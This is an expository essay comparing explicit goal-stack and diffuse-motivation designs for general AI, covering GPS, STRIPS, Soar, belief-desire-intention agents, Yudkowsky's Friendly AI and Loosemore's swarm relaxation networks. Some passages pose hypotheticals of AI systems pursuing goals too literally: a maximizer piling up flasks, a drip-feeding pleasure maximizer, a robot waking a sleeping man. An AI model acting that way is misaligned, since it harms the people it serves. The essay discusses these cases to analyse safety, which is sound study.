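# Goal stacks and diffuse motivation in the design of general AI

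## Goals, subgoals and motives: the terms of the dispute

An artificial general intelligence, or general AI, is a machine that can do many different kinds of task, including tasks its builders never prepared it for. It needs some mechanism that determines what it does next, which researchers call its motivation system or goal system. They have proposed two broad designs. In one, the machine holds an explicit goal, breaks it into smaller goals and works through them in order. In the other, many weak and often conflicting motives act on the machine at once, and no single motive determines what it does. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher at Wells College in New York State, drew the contrast most sharply and argued that the second design is both more capable and safer.

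A household robot shows where the two designs differ. A woman asks the robot to make tea for her father. The robot goes to the kitchen, finds the kettle empty, fills it, boils the water, makes the tea and carries the cup to the living room, where the father is asleep in his chair.

If the robot runs on an explicit goal, its next move depends on how the designer worded that goal. If the goal is "a cup of tea stands within his reach", the robot sets the cup down beside a sleeping man and leaves. If it is "he has drunk a cup of tea", the robot wakes him. The daughter probably wanted neither, but the robot ignores the fact that he is asleep unless the designer thought to include it. If the robot runs on many weak motives, a tendency to do as people ask pushes it towards the chair, while others discourage it from making noise near a sleeper, leaving hot liquid where a hand might knock it over,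 and wasting tea. The robot might take the cup back to the kitchen and look in again later. If its motives are almost evenly balanced, it might also hesitate in the doorway until the tea is cold.

Nick Hawes's *A survey of motivation frameworks for intelligent systems* (2011) is also built around a household-robot scenario. Hawes observed that much research addresses how to achieve a goal, and much less addresses how and why a machine should come to have one. His framework separates encoding the system's needs, generating particular goals from those needs, and selecting which goals to act on. In the tea case, the daughter's request supplies the goal, so a planner only has to achieve it. The sleeping father raises the neglected questions of where a goal such as "let him sleep" would come from and what would give it priority over the tea.

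### The vocabulary

A goal is a state of affairs that a system acts to bring about. A subgoal is a goal that the system adopts only because achieving it helps to achieve another. For example, a robot making tea fills the kettle because it needs boiling water. A goal stack is an ordered list of explicit goals in which the system works on the newest subgoal first and removes it once it is achieved. While the robot is filling the kettle, its stack contains, from bottom to top: a person has tea; the cup contains tea; the water has boiled; the kettle is full.

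The top goal is the one that every subgoal serves. The name is confusing because this goal is at the bottom of the stack but has the highest authority. *Novamente goal system*, a 2002 post on the SL4 mailing list, describes a strict version of the idea, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, had proposed the year before. In this version, Friendliness to humans is at the top of a hierarchy, and the AI pursues any other goal only as far as it believes this helps achieve Friendliness.

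A drive is a standing need that grows stronger as some quantity moves away from its target level. A robot's need to recharge, for example, grows as its battery runs down, and recharging relieves the drive without removing it. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) uses the word differently, for tendencies such as self-improvement that Omohundro expects in sufficiently advanced AI of any design unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro is predicting behaviour, whereas a drive in the ordinary robotics sense is a component that a designer installs.

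A weak constraint is a preference that counts slightly for or against a state of the system and that other preferences can outweigh. "Keep quiet near sleeping people" is a weak constraint if a fire alarm overrides it easily and a request for tea overrides it only sometimes. Diffuse motivation is the control of behaviour by many motives and weak constraints acting together, rather than by a single goal. In Loosemore's version, they act through constraint relaxation, a process in which many linked units adjust to one another until they violate few constraints.

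"General intelligence" must be defined carefully, because a definition can decide the dispute in advance. In the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel defines intelligence as "achieving complex goals in complex environments". This makes goals part of the word's meaning, but a system could meet the definition whether or not its goals are written down inside it. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, instead lists abilities: learning new concepts, interacting with physical objects, and behaving with coherent purpose in the real world. The list is vaguer but suits the comparison better, because a machine of either design could have or lack these abilities.

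### Three choices that a designer can make separately

The phrase "goal stacks against diffuse motives" lumps together how many final goals a machine has, in what form it stores them, and how they control its behaviour.

Yudkowsky's Friendliness hierarchy has one final goal, while Pei Wang, another AI researcher, argued for several. *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* (Wang, 2012) argues that a general system should always maintain multiple goals with separate specifications, some accurate and fully achievable, others vague and only partly achievable. "Bring the tea" would be an accurate goal, and "keep the household contented" a vague one. Wang's goals restrict one another, but each remains a distinct item. A machine can therefore have many conflicting goals without storing them diffusely.

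An explicit goal is a statement in a language the machine reasons in, and an engineer can find, read and delete it. A goal spread over many units exists only as a regularity in what they do together. A robot might reliably keep quiet at night because dim light slows its motors and slow motors make less noise, although its program contains no instruction about quiet. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that nature gets its flexibility in much this way. In 1986 he described activity that is not "for" anything at first and that some highly distributed process then enlists for a modest role. Having a single objective does not make a goal explicit either. Engineers can train a neural network only to win at chess, and no unit in the finished network will hold the sentence "win the game".

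The remaining difference is in control. On a stack, the newest entry determines the action while the other entries wait. Under competition, several motives bear on every action and the strongest combination prevails. In his doctoral thesis in computer science, Philip Agre (1988) argued that contingency and improvisation are central to everyday activity, and complained that computational theories marginalised them by treating such activity as the construction and execution of plans. His complaint is about control and does not rule out explicit goals, since a machine could improvise from moment to moment in pursuit of one. A designer who makes every goal explicit must still decide how to hold them. *The Motivational and Meta-Cognitive Subsystems*, a set of slides by Wilson, Helie and Sun on a computer model of the mind named Clarion, lists two structures for this, a goal list and a goal stack,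 and places both alongside a set of drives.

Four systems show how the choices combine. The General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed from the late 1950s, compared the present state with the goal and set subgoals to remove the differences. Stoytchev and Arkin (2001) tested a robot on delivering faxes in an office building. Its architecture combined planning, reactive control and motivational drives. Loosemore's "swarm relaxation" machine is a proposed general AI that would run entirely on constraint relaxation. A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, memory and a task to complete. It runs inside a scaffold, an ordinary program that stores its plans and calls its tools.

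| System | Final goals | Form of the goals | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Problem Solver | One: the problem its user sets | Explicit | Stack |
| Fax robot of Stoytchev and Arkin | Many: a mission plus standing drives | Mission explicit, drives held as levels | Mixed |
| Swarm relaxation machine of Loosemore | Many | Spread over many units | Competition |
| Language-model agent | Usually one task, plus tendencies from training | Task written out as text, tendencies spread through the network | Mixed: a stored plan orders the steps, and the model weighs its whole context at each one |

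Only the General Problem Solver and the swarm relaxation machine are at opposite ends of every column, and the second is hypothetical. This matters because a design with a fault in one column may still be sound in the others. If the robot blunders because it considers only its current subgoal, the designer can change the control method and keep the explicit goal.

### Why a goal stack is not a utility maximizer

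Much of the writing on AI risk concerns a different machine, the utility maximizer: an agent that picks the action with the highest expected score on a numerical scale of outcomes. For each available action *a* it calculates

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) · U(*s*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *s*, P(*s* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome if the agent takes the action, and U(*s*) is the score of that outcome.

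"A cup of tea stands within his reach" is an achievement goal, which is finished once a stated condition holds. When the robot's sensors report the cup in place, the goal leaves the stack, the stack is empty and the robot stops. Suppose instead that a maximizer scores 1 if the father has drinkable tea when he wakes and 0 if he does not. One cup on the table gives a 90% chance of this, a flask beside it raises the chance to 97%, and a second flask raises it to 98%. Unless the score also subtracts points for flasks and effort, adding the second flask has a higher expected score than stopping at one, and adding a third has a higher one still. No condition finishes the maximizer's work, so it may stand still for a time, but only while standing still has the highest expected score.

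Builders and theorists of such agents describe them in these terms. The agent of Liu and colleagues (2014) continually plans to increase its cumulative reward, and it pursues goals only for what they will add to that total. When Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm warned in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) that human values are hard to specify, they had in mind an AI with a utility function that assigns value to states of affairs. The scenario in Loosemore's title, which he took from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, likewise involves a computer programmed to maximize human pleasure, which might put everybody on a dopamine drip.

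Loosemore himself treats the goal stack and the utility maximizer as one machine. The "motivation and goal management" system he attributes to his opponents contains goal statements, machinery that analyses them into subgoals, and an expected utility function that the AI seeks to maximize. An engineer could build this combination, using the utility function to choose a plan and the stack to carry it out. But an argument about a machine that never finishes needs further work before it applies to one that stops when the cup is on the table. Achievement goals have their own dangers, since a robot with "he has drunk a cup of tea" in its stack may keep shaking the old man's shoulder until he drinks it.

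One could also add up all the weak constraints in a diffuse system and call the total its utility. Loosemore would reply that this total does not drive the machine's behavior, because in his design the machine either does not calculate utilities or gives them no pivotal role. The two kinds of system would still differ in mechanism, since a relaxing system settles into a stable state close to where it started, while a maximizer compares the expected scores of whatever plans it can find, however strange.

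### Where the contrast comes from

In October 2005 Loosemore did not yet treat the two designs as rivals. Michael Wilson's reply on the SL4 list, *Re: Loosemore's Proposal* (2005), quotes him as proposing a "motivational/emotional system that is distinct from the immediate goal stack" but related to it. Wilson answered that Loosemore was attacking a kind of logic-based AI that hardly anyone on the list still pursued, and that researchers had been experimenting with systems of many local interactions for at least two decades.

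The contrast between the two kinds of motivation had sharpened by 2 February 2011, when another member of the extropy-chat mailing list asked Loosemore whether he was implying that humans are safe. He replied in *Safety of human-like motivation systems* (Loosemore 2011) that they are not, but that their kind of motivation could be. He described thinking as a swarm of simple agents that settle into stable arrangements with their neighbours, and motivation as "a diffuse collection of agents" that push the swarm to want certain things. At a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence at Stanford in March 2014, Loosemore contrasted "Canonical Logical AI" with "Swarm Relaxation Intelligence". He traced the goal management of the former to Newell and Simon's means-ends analysis, the method behind the General Problem Solver. Neither the post nor the paper uses the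 term "goal stack", but the paper describes subgoal machinery of that kind.

Loosemore makes two claims. The one about capability is that goal stacks are too brittle to reach general intelligence, meaning they fail abruptly when conditions differ slightly from those the designer foresaw. He argues that constraint relaxation produces a flexible intelligence that tolerates noise and lacks the brittleness typical of logic-based systems. His evidence in 2014 was mostly that no general AI of the logical type existed, while about seven billion swarm relaxation intelligences did, namely people. This evidence is weaker than it looks because he assumes that human minds work by constraint relaxation, which is part of what he has to show, and because he compares machines with organisms. He concedes in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the paper, that nobody had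 built a swarm relaxation AGI either.

In a 2011 post, Loosemore argues that diffuse motivation is less likely to produce catastrophic behaviour than an explicit goal, which he considers a single point of failure. He reasons that if a machine starts with broad empathy for humans, and its designers leave out the selfishness and aggression that evolution gave people, any bizarre new motive would have to break a great many mutually reinforcing constraints at once. He infers that the machine would develop only ideas consistent with its empathy, that it would preserve the empathy if it redesigned itself, and that accidental damage would be very unlikely to leave it with violent motives.

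All of this depends on the machine starting out with the right motives. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, pressed that point four months later in a reply to Loosemore, *Isn't Bostrom seriously bordering on the reactionary?* (Sandberg, 2011). He agreed that a single top goal is a risk, but wrote that designers of any safe general AI must be able to predict that a motivation is safe and then implement it properly. He thought predicting safety had turned out to be significantly harder than most people had expected.

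## The case for an explicit stack of goals

Sandberg demanded that designers be able to predict what a motivation will make a machine do. Explicit goals have an advantage here because an engineer can look up a goal that another engineer wrote down. From the late 1950s onwards, the people who built machines with explicit goals also argued that splitting a goal into subgoals makes long tasks tractable, that a stored goal survives interruption, that a program can detect clashes between written goals in advance, and that a designer can read and correct what the machine is trying to do.

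### Means-ends analysis

Newell, Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw presented the General Problem Solver, or GPS, at a conference in Paris in June 1959, and Computers and Automation (1959) printed their paper the next month. They built the program to reproduce the reasoning of college students who solved logic problems while thinking aloud. Its main method was means-ends analysis, which they illustrated with a parent who wants to take a son to nursery school. The difference between what the parent has and wants is distance, and a car changes distance. The car won't start because it needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but the parent needs a telephone to tell the shop to bring one.

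To mechanise this reasoning, GPS works with objects, which are states of the problem, and operators, which turn one object into another. In chess the objects are positions and the operators are legal moves. The program also has a table that links each kind of difference to the operators that affect it, and a ranking of differences by difficulty. It then works with three kinds of goal, which call one another:

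- To transform object *a* into object *b*, GPS compares the two, picks the most important difference and sets a subgoal of reducing it. Success produces a new object *c*, and GPS sets the goal of transforming *c* into *b*.
- To reduce a difference, GPS finds an operator relevant to it and sets a subgoal of applying that operator.
- To apply an operator to *a*, GPS checks whether *a* has the form that the operator requires. If it doesn't, GPS sets a subgoal of transforming *a* into that form, which is a goal of the first kind again.

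Before working on a goal, GPS estimates whether it is worthwhile and likely to be achieved, and drops it if not. The general principle is to replace a goal with "the achievement of a set of easier goals". Newell, Shaw and Simon admitted in Computers and Automation that this was only a rule of thumb, and that no chess or checkers program of the time made essential use of it.

Subgoals can greatly reduce the number of action sequences a robot has to consider. Suppose a robot can take any of ten actions at each step and a task needs twelve steps. There are 10¹² possible sequences. If three intermediate subgoals divide the task into four stretches of three actions, and the robot can solve each stretch separately, it has to consider at most 4 × 10³ = 4,000 sequences. In general, with *b* actions available, *n* steps and *k* equal stretches, the search shrinks from *bⁿ* to *k* · *b*^(*n*/*k*).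 The saving depends on dividing the task in sensible places, and on the robot not undoing one stretch while it completes another. GPS used its table of differences to decide where to divide a task. People supplied that table, although the inventors thought a program could easily work out the entries itself.

When Newell and Simon received the Turing Award, the presenter credited them with showing that mechanisms of this kind suffice to solve interesting problems (remarks printed with Newell and Simon, 1976). The psychologist John Anderson (1993) went further, claiming that problem solving organizes human thought and mainly takes the form of means-ends analysis. His group later removed the goal stack from ACT-R, its model of the mind.

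### The stack in STRIPS

STRIPS, a planning program from the Stanford Research Institute, made the stack easy to see. It planned for Shakey, a wheeled robot that pushed boxes between rooms. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, represented the world as a set of logical formulas, such as "box B is at location b". They described each operator by a precondition, which has to hold before the robot can use it, an add list of formulas that it makes true, and a delete list of formulas that may no longer be true afterwards. If the precondition of an operator *o* follows from the current model *M*, the new model is

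*M*′ = (*M* − Delete(*o*)) ∪ Add(*o*).

Any formula on neither list carries over unchanged. Cordell Green's planner, built before STRIPS, lacked this convention. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) pointed out in *STRIPS* that Green's planner needed a special axiom for each relation that an action left alone, and that after every move it might have to prove again that a box was still where it had been.

The table below describes five operators for the tea task in this format. It is deliberately sparse.

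| Operator | Precondition | Add list | Delete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the kitchen | The robot is in the living room | The robot is in the kitchen | The robot is in the living room |
| Fill the kettle | The robot is in the kitchen | The kettle is full | The kettle is empty |
| Boil the kettle | The kettle is full | The water has boiled | Nothing |
| Make the tea | The water has boiled | The cup contains tea | The cup is empty; the kettle is full |
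| Carry the cup | The cup contains tea | He has tea; the robot is in the living room | The robot is in the kitchen |

STRIPS tries to prove the newest goal from its model of the world. If the proof fails, it looks for an operator whose add list would help complete the proof, and pushes that operator's precondition onto the front of the goal list. If the proof succeeds, it pops the goal, applies the operator that was waiting for it, and tries the next goal.

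| Step | Newest goal | Goals waiting | What STRIPS does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | He has tea | 0 | False. Chooses "carry the cup" and pushes its precondition |
| 2 | The cup contains tea | 1 | False. Chooses "make the tea" and pushes its precondition |
| 3 | The water has boiled | 2 | False. Chooses "boil the kettle" and pushes its precondition |
| 4 | The kettle is full | 3 | False. Chooses "fill the kettle" and pushes its precondition |
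| 5 | The robot is in the kitchen | 4 | False. Chooses "go to the kitchen" and pushes its precondition |
| 6 | The robot is in the living room | 5 | True. Pops it and applies "go to the kitchen" |
| 7 | The robot is in the kitchen | 4 | True. Pops it and applies "fill the kettle" |
| 8 | The kettle is full | 3 | True. Pops it and applies "boil the kettle" |
| 9 | The water has boiled | 2 | True. Pops it and applies "make the tea" |
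| 10 | The cup contains tea | 1 | True. Pops it and applies "carry the cup" |
| 11 | He has tea | 0 | True. The plan is complete |

The robot has not moved yet, because STRIPS has applied the operators only to its model. STRIPS found the operators by reasoning backwards from the tea, and the robot will carry them out in the opposite order, starting with the walk to the kitchen.

The real program also had to choose between alternatives, since several operators may help with the same goal. It kept a tree of possibilities, each pairing a world model with its own goal list, and used a scoring function to decide which to extend next. Fikes and Nilsson wrote that trying every applicable action at every point would have produced "an undesirably large tree". In an example they worked through by hand, the robot must bring one box to a given place and get another box away from where it stands. The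 goal list grows to three entries, shrinks to one, grows to two and shrinks to one again, and the resulting plan is a walk and two pushes.

### When to keep a goal and when to drop it

The robot Shakey often ended up in a state that its planner had not expected, because its model of the world, its movements, or both were inaccurate. *STRIPS, a retrospective* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1993) describes the program that dealt with this. For each point in the plan, the program worked out a "kernel", the set of facts that must hold for the remaining steps to succeed. After every action, it checked whether the final goal was true, then checked the kernels in order, starting with the one before the last step and working backwards. It resumed the plan from the first kernel that held, and had the planner make a new one if none did.

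This makes a stored goal persistent. If the daughter fills the kettle while the robot is on its way to the kitchen, the robot skips that step. If it spills the tea, it makes another cup from the water it has already boiled. If the doorbell rings halfway through, the goal is still on the list when the robot comes back. A machine that only responds to its surroundings would need something in the room to prompt it again, and a sleeping man gives no sign that anyone asked for tea. Current language-model agents keep written task lists partly for this reason.

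Soar, a general architecture that John Laird, Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed in the 1980s, instead creates subgoals to resolve impasses. The University at Buffalo's course page *GPS* (2002) lists Soar as a descendant of GPS. Soar's rules propose operators and express preferences among them, and a fixed procedure picks one. An impasse occurs when the rules propose nothing, leave several proposals tied, contradict one another, or select an operator that the system lacks the knowledge to carry out.

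Suppose the robot finds both green and black tea and has no rule for choosing. The tie produces a subgoal, in which the robot can simulate serving each and compare the results. Once it forms a preference, the impasse ends and Soar removes the subgoal along with anything stacked on it. Soar also saves a new rule, so the same tie should not cause another impasse. The designer never had to write a "choose a tea" goal. Rules keep matching at every level of the stack, so the robot can still respond to events outside the newest subgoal. If the father wakes and asks for coffee, a decision at an older level changes and the robot no longer needs to choose a tea.

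A robot that never reconsiders its goal of making tea will keep looking for tea in a house that has none, but if it reconsiders its whole situation before lifting each spoon, it will never finish. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that intentions exist partly to solve this problem for creatures with limited time to think. Someone who intends to make tea treats the matter as settled, thinks about how to make it, and ignores incompatible options unless something important comes up. Belief-desire-intention agents are programs built on this idea, with separate stores for the agent's beliefs, desires and commitments. In many of these programs, each intention is a stack of partly executed plans, and the agent holds several such stacks at once.

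In 1991, Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff set out three policies for giving up an intention. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also gives up when it believes success is no longer possible. An open-minded agent keeps an intention only while it still has the underlying goal, so the robot would stop if the daughter withdrew her request. How often an agent should reconsider depends on its surroundings. When David Kinny and Georgeff tested agents that same year in a simulated world of tiles and holes, those that stuck to their plans did better when the world changed slowly, and those that frequently reconsidered did better when it changed fast. The designer of a stack can choose the policy and change it without changing the goals.

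### Finding conflicts and correcting mistakes

If a robot stores "he has drunk a cup of tea" and "he is asleep" as separate goals, a program can detect that they clash before the robot acts. The program compares the delete lists of the planned actions with the conditions that the other goals require, and finds "he is asleep" on the delete list of the operator "wake him". STRIPS did not use this information fully. Fikes and Nilsson acknowledged in 1993 that it chose operators by their add lists and ignored what they deleted. The Sussman anomaly, a small block-stacking puzzle in which achieving one goal undoes another, exposed the weakness, and later planners check for such clashes systematically. But these checks cover only listed effects, and the table above does not list the noise of a boiling kettle.

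A mistake in the table also shows how correction works. If the kettle is full at the start, STRIPS finds "the kettle is full" true at step 4 and applies "boil the kettle" while the robot is still in the living room, and no later step moves the robot to the kitchen. An engineer who reads the plan can trace the fault to a single row, where the designer forgot to require that the robot be beside the kettle, and can fix it by adding that precondition. When a user asked SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program for moving simulated blocks, why it had moved a block, the program answered by looking up the goal that the move had served.

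In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) turned this kind of readability into a principle for safe AI. He calls the goals that the AI wants for their own sake supergoals. If A is desirable and the AI predicts that B will lead to A, then B becomes desirable too, but only while A remains desirable and the prediction stands. He calls a goal system "cleanly causal" if it contains only supergoals, beliefs and decisions. A subgoal in such a system is just a belief about what leads to what.

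An action is not always desirable just because a chain of predictions connects it to a goal. For example, an AI whose goal is to make a father content might predict that drinking tea normally makes him content and that waking him normally gets him to drink tea. If being woken never leaves him content, the AI should give no value to waking him, even though both predictions seem sound. Yudkowsky expects a good reasoner to notice such exceptions for the same reason it notices any other false prediction.

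Friendliness, the single supergoal of Yudkowsky's design, "does not overrule other goals", because the AI doesn't value a goal that doesn't serve Friendliness. Suppose the programmers want the AI to concentrate on improving itself before it helps the people around it. Yudkowsky rejects making self-improvement a second supergoal with a higher value. The programmers want self-improvement because a more capable Friendly AI could do people more good later, and he thinks they should give the AI that reason. If self-improvement ever stops serving that purpose, the AI will stop valuing it.

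The programmers can also tell the AI that one thing leads to another, and the AI treats their statement as evidence. In his worked example, the AI starts with a 10% belief that curiosity leads to discoveries, and it considers its programmers very unlikely to say so if it were false. Their statement raises the belief to 99.9%. He admits that he made up the input numbers. He uses a related calculation to address the worry that an AI which values curiosity only as a means will abandon it after a few failures. If the AI is 98% sure that curiosity succeeds about once in a thousand tries, 416 failures in a row lower its confidence only to 97%, and it takes 6,086 to lower it to 10%. A subgoal can therefore be as persistent as an independent drive and still depend on its purpose.

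Yudkowsky compares this with an associative system, in which desirability spreads between things that resemble or accompany one another. If such a system liked loud noises and saw lightning together with thunder, it would come to like flashes and start flickering its monitor, whether or not any noise followed. He then claims, as a challenge, that a causal system yields many useful behaviours that an associative one would need special effort to produce, can implement any feature of an associative system equally well, and never needs significantly more computation. He put the maximum slowdown at 1%, though no such AI existed on which he could have measured it. The lightning example is also unfair to Loosemore's proposal, in which the links between units could encode what causes what.

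The safety argument is stronger. In a clean system, a mistaken subgoal is a mistaken belief about what leads to the supergoal, so evidence can correct it and the AI has no motive to defend it. The supergoal lacks this protection, because evidence about what leads to Friendliness cannot show that the programmers defined Friendliness badly. Yudkowsky recognized this and wanted the AI to be able to look for a better account of Friendliness than the one it was given. He also warned against taking his diagrams too literally. A box labelled "Fulfill user requests" might stand for a mass of memories and abstracted experience. It would resemble the AI's thinking about as closely as a flowchart resembles a programmer's, so an engineer would learn less from it than from a row of the tea table.

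Yudkowsky's design is not purely a stack either. In its mathematical form, the AI is a utility maximizer with no subgoals, and it scores outcomes by how well they fulfil the supergoals. He brings subgoals back because computing power is limited and they let a mind build a plan piece by piece. A subgoal may outlive its purpose, so he suggests that the AI recheck the whole chain up to the supergoal before any major action. Bratman's agents save time by not reconsidering, in most cases, whether a subgoal still serves its purpose. A designer who wants both the protection of rechecking and the time saved by skipping it has to decide which actions count as major.

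### The ability to pursue any goal

Some writers on AI risk say that general intelligence is just the ability to take any goal as input and steer the world towards it, much as a universal computer can run any program. Goertzel's definition of intelligence is close to this. This view seems to imply that a general AI must have a goal stack.

The definition makes sense only if "any goal" means any goal that people might actually want to set, which is a much smaller class than all mathematically possible objectives. According to the no-free-lunch theorems of optimization, no search method does better than blind search when its results are averaged over all possible objectives. Most of those objectives, such as putting each atom in a house in an arbitrary position, have no pattern that a mind could exploit. The definition must also require more than eventual success, since a robot that acted at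 random for long enough might one day make a cup of tea.

With those limits, the definition implies that the machine needs some internal state that depends on the request and lasts until the job is done. A robot that can make either tea or coffee on request, for example, needs a different state for each. This rules out a machine whose motives no instruction can change. The simplest way to meet the requirement is to store the request, which counts in favour of explicit goals.

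The robot need not break the request into a list of subgoals, or let the newest subgoal alone decide what it does next. In a diffuse system, the request could be one more constraint, strong enough to change the combined effect of the others, and the daughter might see the same behaviour. Nor does a stack guarantee generality. GPS had explicit goals and subgoals, and its inventors called it general because they had separated its problem-solving methods from any particular subject. But as they explained in Computers and Automation, somebody had to define the objects, operators and differences before it could start on a new subject.

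The definition also concerns what a machine can do, and a designer may not want it to do everything it can. In Yudkowsky's design, fulfilling users' requests is a subgoal of Friendliness. His AI might be able to pursue a harmful goal that a user gave it, but it would have no reason to.

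## The case for many weak motives

When someone asks a robot with diffuse motivation for tea, the request strengthens one of the robot's many tendencies instead of adding a goal to a list. The robot's behaviour then depends on how all its tendencies balance at that moment. Supporters of the design claim that it lets everything a machine knows influence what it does, and that no single fault can turn the machine against the people it serves.

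### Swarm relaxation

Loosemore calls his version swarm relaxation and contrasts it with logic-based AI. In a logic-based machine, each basic element of knowledge stands for something in the world, such as a kettle, and contains no active machinery. The elements of a swarm relaxation machine, which he calls atoms, may not stand for anything a person could name. The idea of a kettle might be a pattern of activity across many atoms, some of which are also part of the patterns for jugs, steam and whistling. Each atom probably contains active machinery, so an engineer could not predict what a group of atoms will do from a list of its members.

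In his 2011 post, Loosemore compared constraint relaxation to a soup in which atoms and molecules keep joining into larger molecules. The large molecules correspond to whatever a person has in mind. Sensory input, such as light on the retina, fixes the state of some agents regardless of what their neighbours are doing, and larger structures grow from these agents as if from seeds. The motivation system supplies more seeds. It works by the same relaxation as thinking, so wanting to help someone and recognising a kettle would be the same kind of process.

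The main advantage of a swarm relaxation machine over a goal stack is that facts can influence its decisions without a designer writing them into rules. In the STRIPS table for tea, a fact affects the plan only if a designer wrote it into a precondition or an effect. In a swarm relaxation machine, the facts that old people sleep lightly, that tea goes cold and that the daughter is out until six could each shift the decision slightly, through links the machine formed when it learned those facts.

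Loosemore drew on *Parallel Distributed Processing*, a two-volume 1986 work by a group of psychologists and computer scientists. In its opening chapter, *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton ask why people are so much better than computers at seeing, understanding language and acting in context. They answer that such tasks involve many constraints at once, each vague and any potentially decisive. McClelland describes reaching from his keyboard for a small knob beside a coffee mug. It looked impossible at first, but his arm rose, extended and turned about 90 degrees as it dropped, just in time to miss the mug, and his fingers closed on the knob with his hand upside down. His posture, the joints of his arm and the positions of the mug, the knob and the terminal all shaped the movement. If his brain had ignored any one of them, he would have hit something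 or missed the knob.

McClelland and colleagues also base an argument on speed. A machine that considers constraints one at a time slows down with each one it adds, whereas people get faster when they have more constraints to use. Neurons are too slow for the brain to take so many steps in sequence, so it must weigh the constraints in parallel. The argument is good for brains but weaker for machines, because a computer chip performs billions of operations a second and can simulate a parallel network by updating one unit at a time.

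### The tea example as a network

In a later chapter of the 1986 work, Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues, in *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models*, treat a network as a set of hypotheses with constraints between them. Each unit represents one hypothesis. A positive link joins two hypotheses that tend to hold together, a negative link joins two that exclude each other, and stronger constraints have larger links. One number measures how well a given state of the whole network satisfies the constraints:

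*H* = Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *a*ᵢ *a*ⱼ + Σ *b*ᵢ *a*ᵢ

Here *a*ᵢ is the activity of unit *i*, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. The link between units *i* and *j* has strength *w*ᵢⱼ, and *b*ᵢ is the bias of unit *i*, the support it gets from outside the network. The first sum counts each pair of units once. The chapter calls this number goodness of fit. The name "harmony" comes from Smolensky (1986), who used it for a similar function in *Information Processing in Dynamical Systems*.

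A two-unit network for the tea robot is enough to show how this works. "Serve now" has a bias of 1.0 and "keep warm" has a bias of 0.6. The robot cannot do both with the same cup, so the link between them is −2. When the robot's sensors detect that the father is asleep, the support for "serve now" falls by 0.6 to 0.4.

| State of the network | Harmony if he is awake | Harmony if he is asleep |
|---|---|---|
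| Both units off | 0 | 0 |
| Only "serve now" on | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Only "keep warm" on | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Both units on | −0.4 | −1.0 |

The best state is to serve the tea if he is awake and to keep it warm if he is asleep. Nobody wrote a rule for the sleeping case, and the designer may never have thought of it. Further evidence would change the totals. If he has to take his tablets with the tea at four o'clock, and this adds 0.5 to "serve now", its total rises to 0.9 and serving becomes the best state again. The strength of each piece of evidence still has to be about right, because if the evidence of sleep had taken off only 0.3, the robot would have served the tea while he slept. Somebody must set these strengths, or the machine must learn them.

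Each unit adds its own bias to the weights of its links from the units that are on, then turns on if the total is above zero and off otherwise. No part of the network calculates *H*. The physicist John Hopfield showed in 1982 that when the links are symmetrical and the units update one at a time, this local rule never lowers the harmony of the whole network. Harmony rises until no change to a single unit would increase it. Harmony also differs from a utility maximizer's score because it measures states of the network, not outcomes in the world.

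A network that only moves to states of higher harmony can stop before it reaches the best one. Suppose the father is asleep, both units are off, and "serve now" happens to update first. Its total is 0.4, so it turns on. "Keep warm" then has a total of 0.6 − 2 = −1.4 and stays off. The network is stuck with a harmony of 0.4, although 0.6 is available, because it would have to turn "serve now" off first and drop to 0. If "keep warm" had updated first, the network would have reached the best state. The same thing happens if the network settles on "serve now" while the father is awake and he then nods off. The support for serving falls to 0.4, which is still above zero, so the robot serves the tea.

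Noise can free a stuck network. One way to add it is to have each unit turn on with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*n*/*T*)), where *n* is the unit's total and *T* is a setting called the temperature. At high temperatures the units switch almost at random, and at low temperatures they nearly always follow the rule. The table gives the results for the tea network when the father is asleep.

| Temperature | Time spent on "keep warm" alone | Time spent on "serve now" alone | Chance that one update turns "serve now" off when it alone is on |
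|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 32% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 71% | 26% | 12% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 2% | 0.03% |

The shares of time are long-run averages. A cold network nearly always ends up in the better state, but it may need thousands of updates to leave the worse one. A warm network leaves quickly but then keeps switching between states. Rumelhart and colleagues mention the usual compromise, annealing, in which the temperature starts high and falls gradually. Under some conditions this ensures that the network finds the best state if it has enough time, but a robot holding a cup of tea may not have that much time.

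With more units, a network's constraints can rule out nearly all of its states. The same chapter describes a network of 16 units that interprets a drawing of a wire cube, which people can see as facing left or right. Eight units support each interpretation. The network has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible states, but with weak input it almost always settled into one of these two interpretations. With strong input it occasionally settled into a third, an impossible cube with two front faces. The network stayed coherent only while its constraints were strong compared with the input.

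One network plays noughts and crosses with 67 units: 18 represent the board, 9 represent the possible moves, and 40 detect patterns along the lines. A detector that finds two of the player's own pieces in an open line strongly excites the winning move, and one that finds two enemy pieces strongly excites the block. The other detectors add weaker support for useful squares. No unit represents the goal of winning. When two moves have almost equal support, the network sometimes makes the slightly worse one, but it never does this when it can win at once or must block. A household robot ought likewise to err only in small matters.

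This network goes on to its next move because its last move and the opponent's reply have changed the board. When its surroundings don't change, a relaxation network settles into one state and stays there. Rumelhart and colleagues saw this as a problem, since people can move from one thought to the next without a change in their surroundings. They proposed a second network that predicts the result of an action, so that the two together can play through an imagined game. They also proposed that a goal could be a pattern of activity that feeds into the network alongside sensory input. Such a pattern would let the robot keep working on the tea after leaving the room where the daughter asked for it. It would also store her request, as a stack does, but in a different form.

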